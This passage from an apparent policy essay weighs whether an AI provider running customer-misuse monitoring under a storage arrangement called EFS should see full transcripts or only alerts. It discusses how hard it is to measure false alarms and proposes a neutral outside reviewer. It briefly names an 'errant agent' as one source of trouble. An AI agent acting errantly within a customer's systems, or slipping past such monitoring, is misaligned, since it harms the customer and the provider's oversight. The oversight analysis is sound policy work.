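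Those who want the provider to have the content can point to what Anthropic has learned by reading it. Its accounts of the large hacking campaigns, which no single customer could have written, identify the kinds of victim, separate successful thefts from failed ones and describe techniques that other companies can look out for. A provider that receives only alerts will know less about new attack methods, and under EFS it has also promised not to train its classifiers on the stored data.

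Anthropic will also have trouble telling how good its monitoring is. Suppose it sends out 100 Safety Cases and customers report that 90 were false alarms. The monitor may be poor, or some customers may be hiding misuse or closing cases without much thought. A reviewer could check a sample if Anthropic had the text. Without it, Anthropic can test the monitor on staged attacks, but it would learn how many attacks the monitor catches and little about how often it wrongly flags honest customers.

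An alert is probably enough for most trouble at a large, vetted company, because that trouble is more likely to come from a thief, a careless employee or an errant agent than from management. It isn't enough when the company itself is guilty or when an attack spans many companies. As a compromise, the customer and provider could agree in advance on an outside reviewer, such as a law firm or auditor with the right clearances, who could open disputed transcripts and tell the provider only whether the customer's explanation was true. The bank would have to let one more party read its transcripts, but it could choose that party and add it to its list of people with access to inside information.
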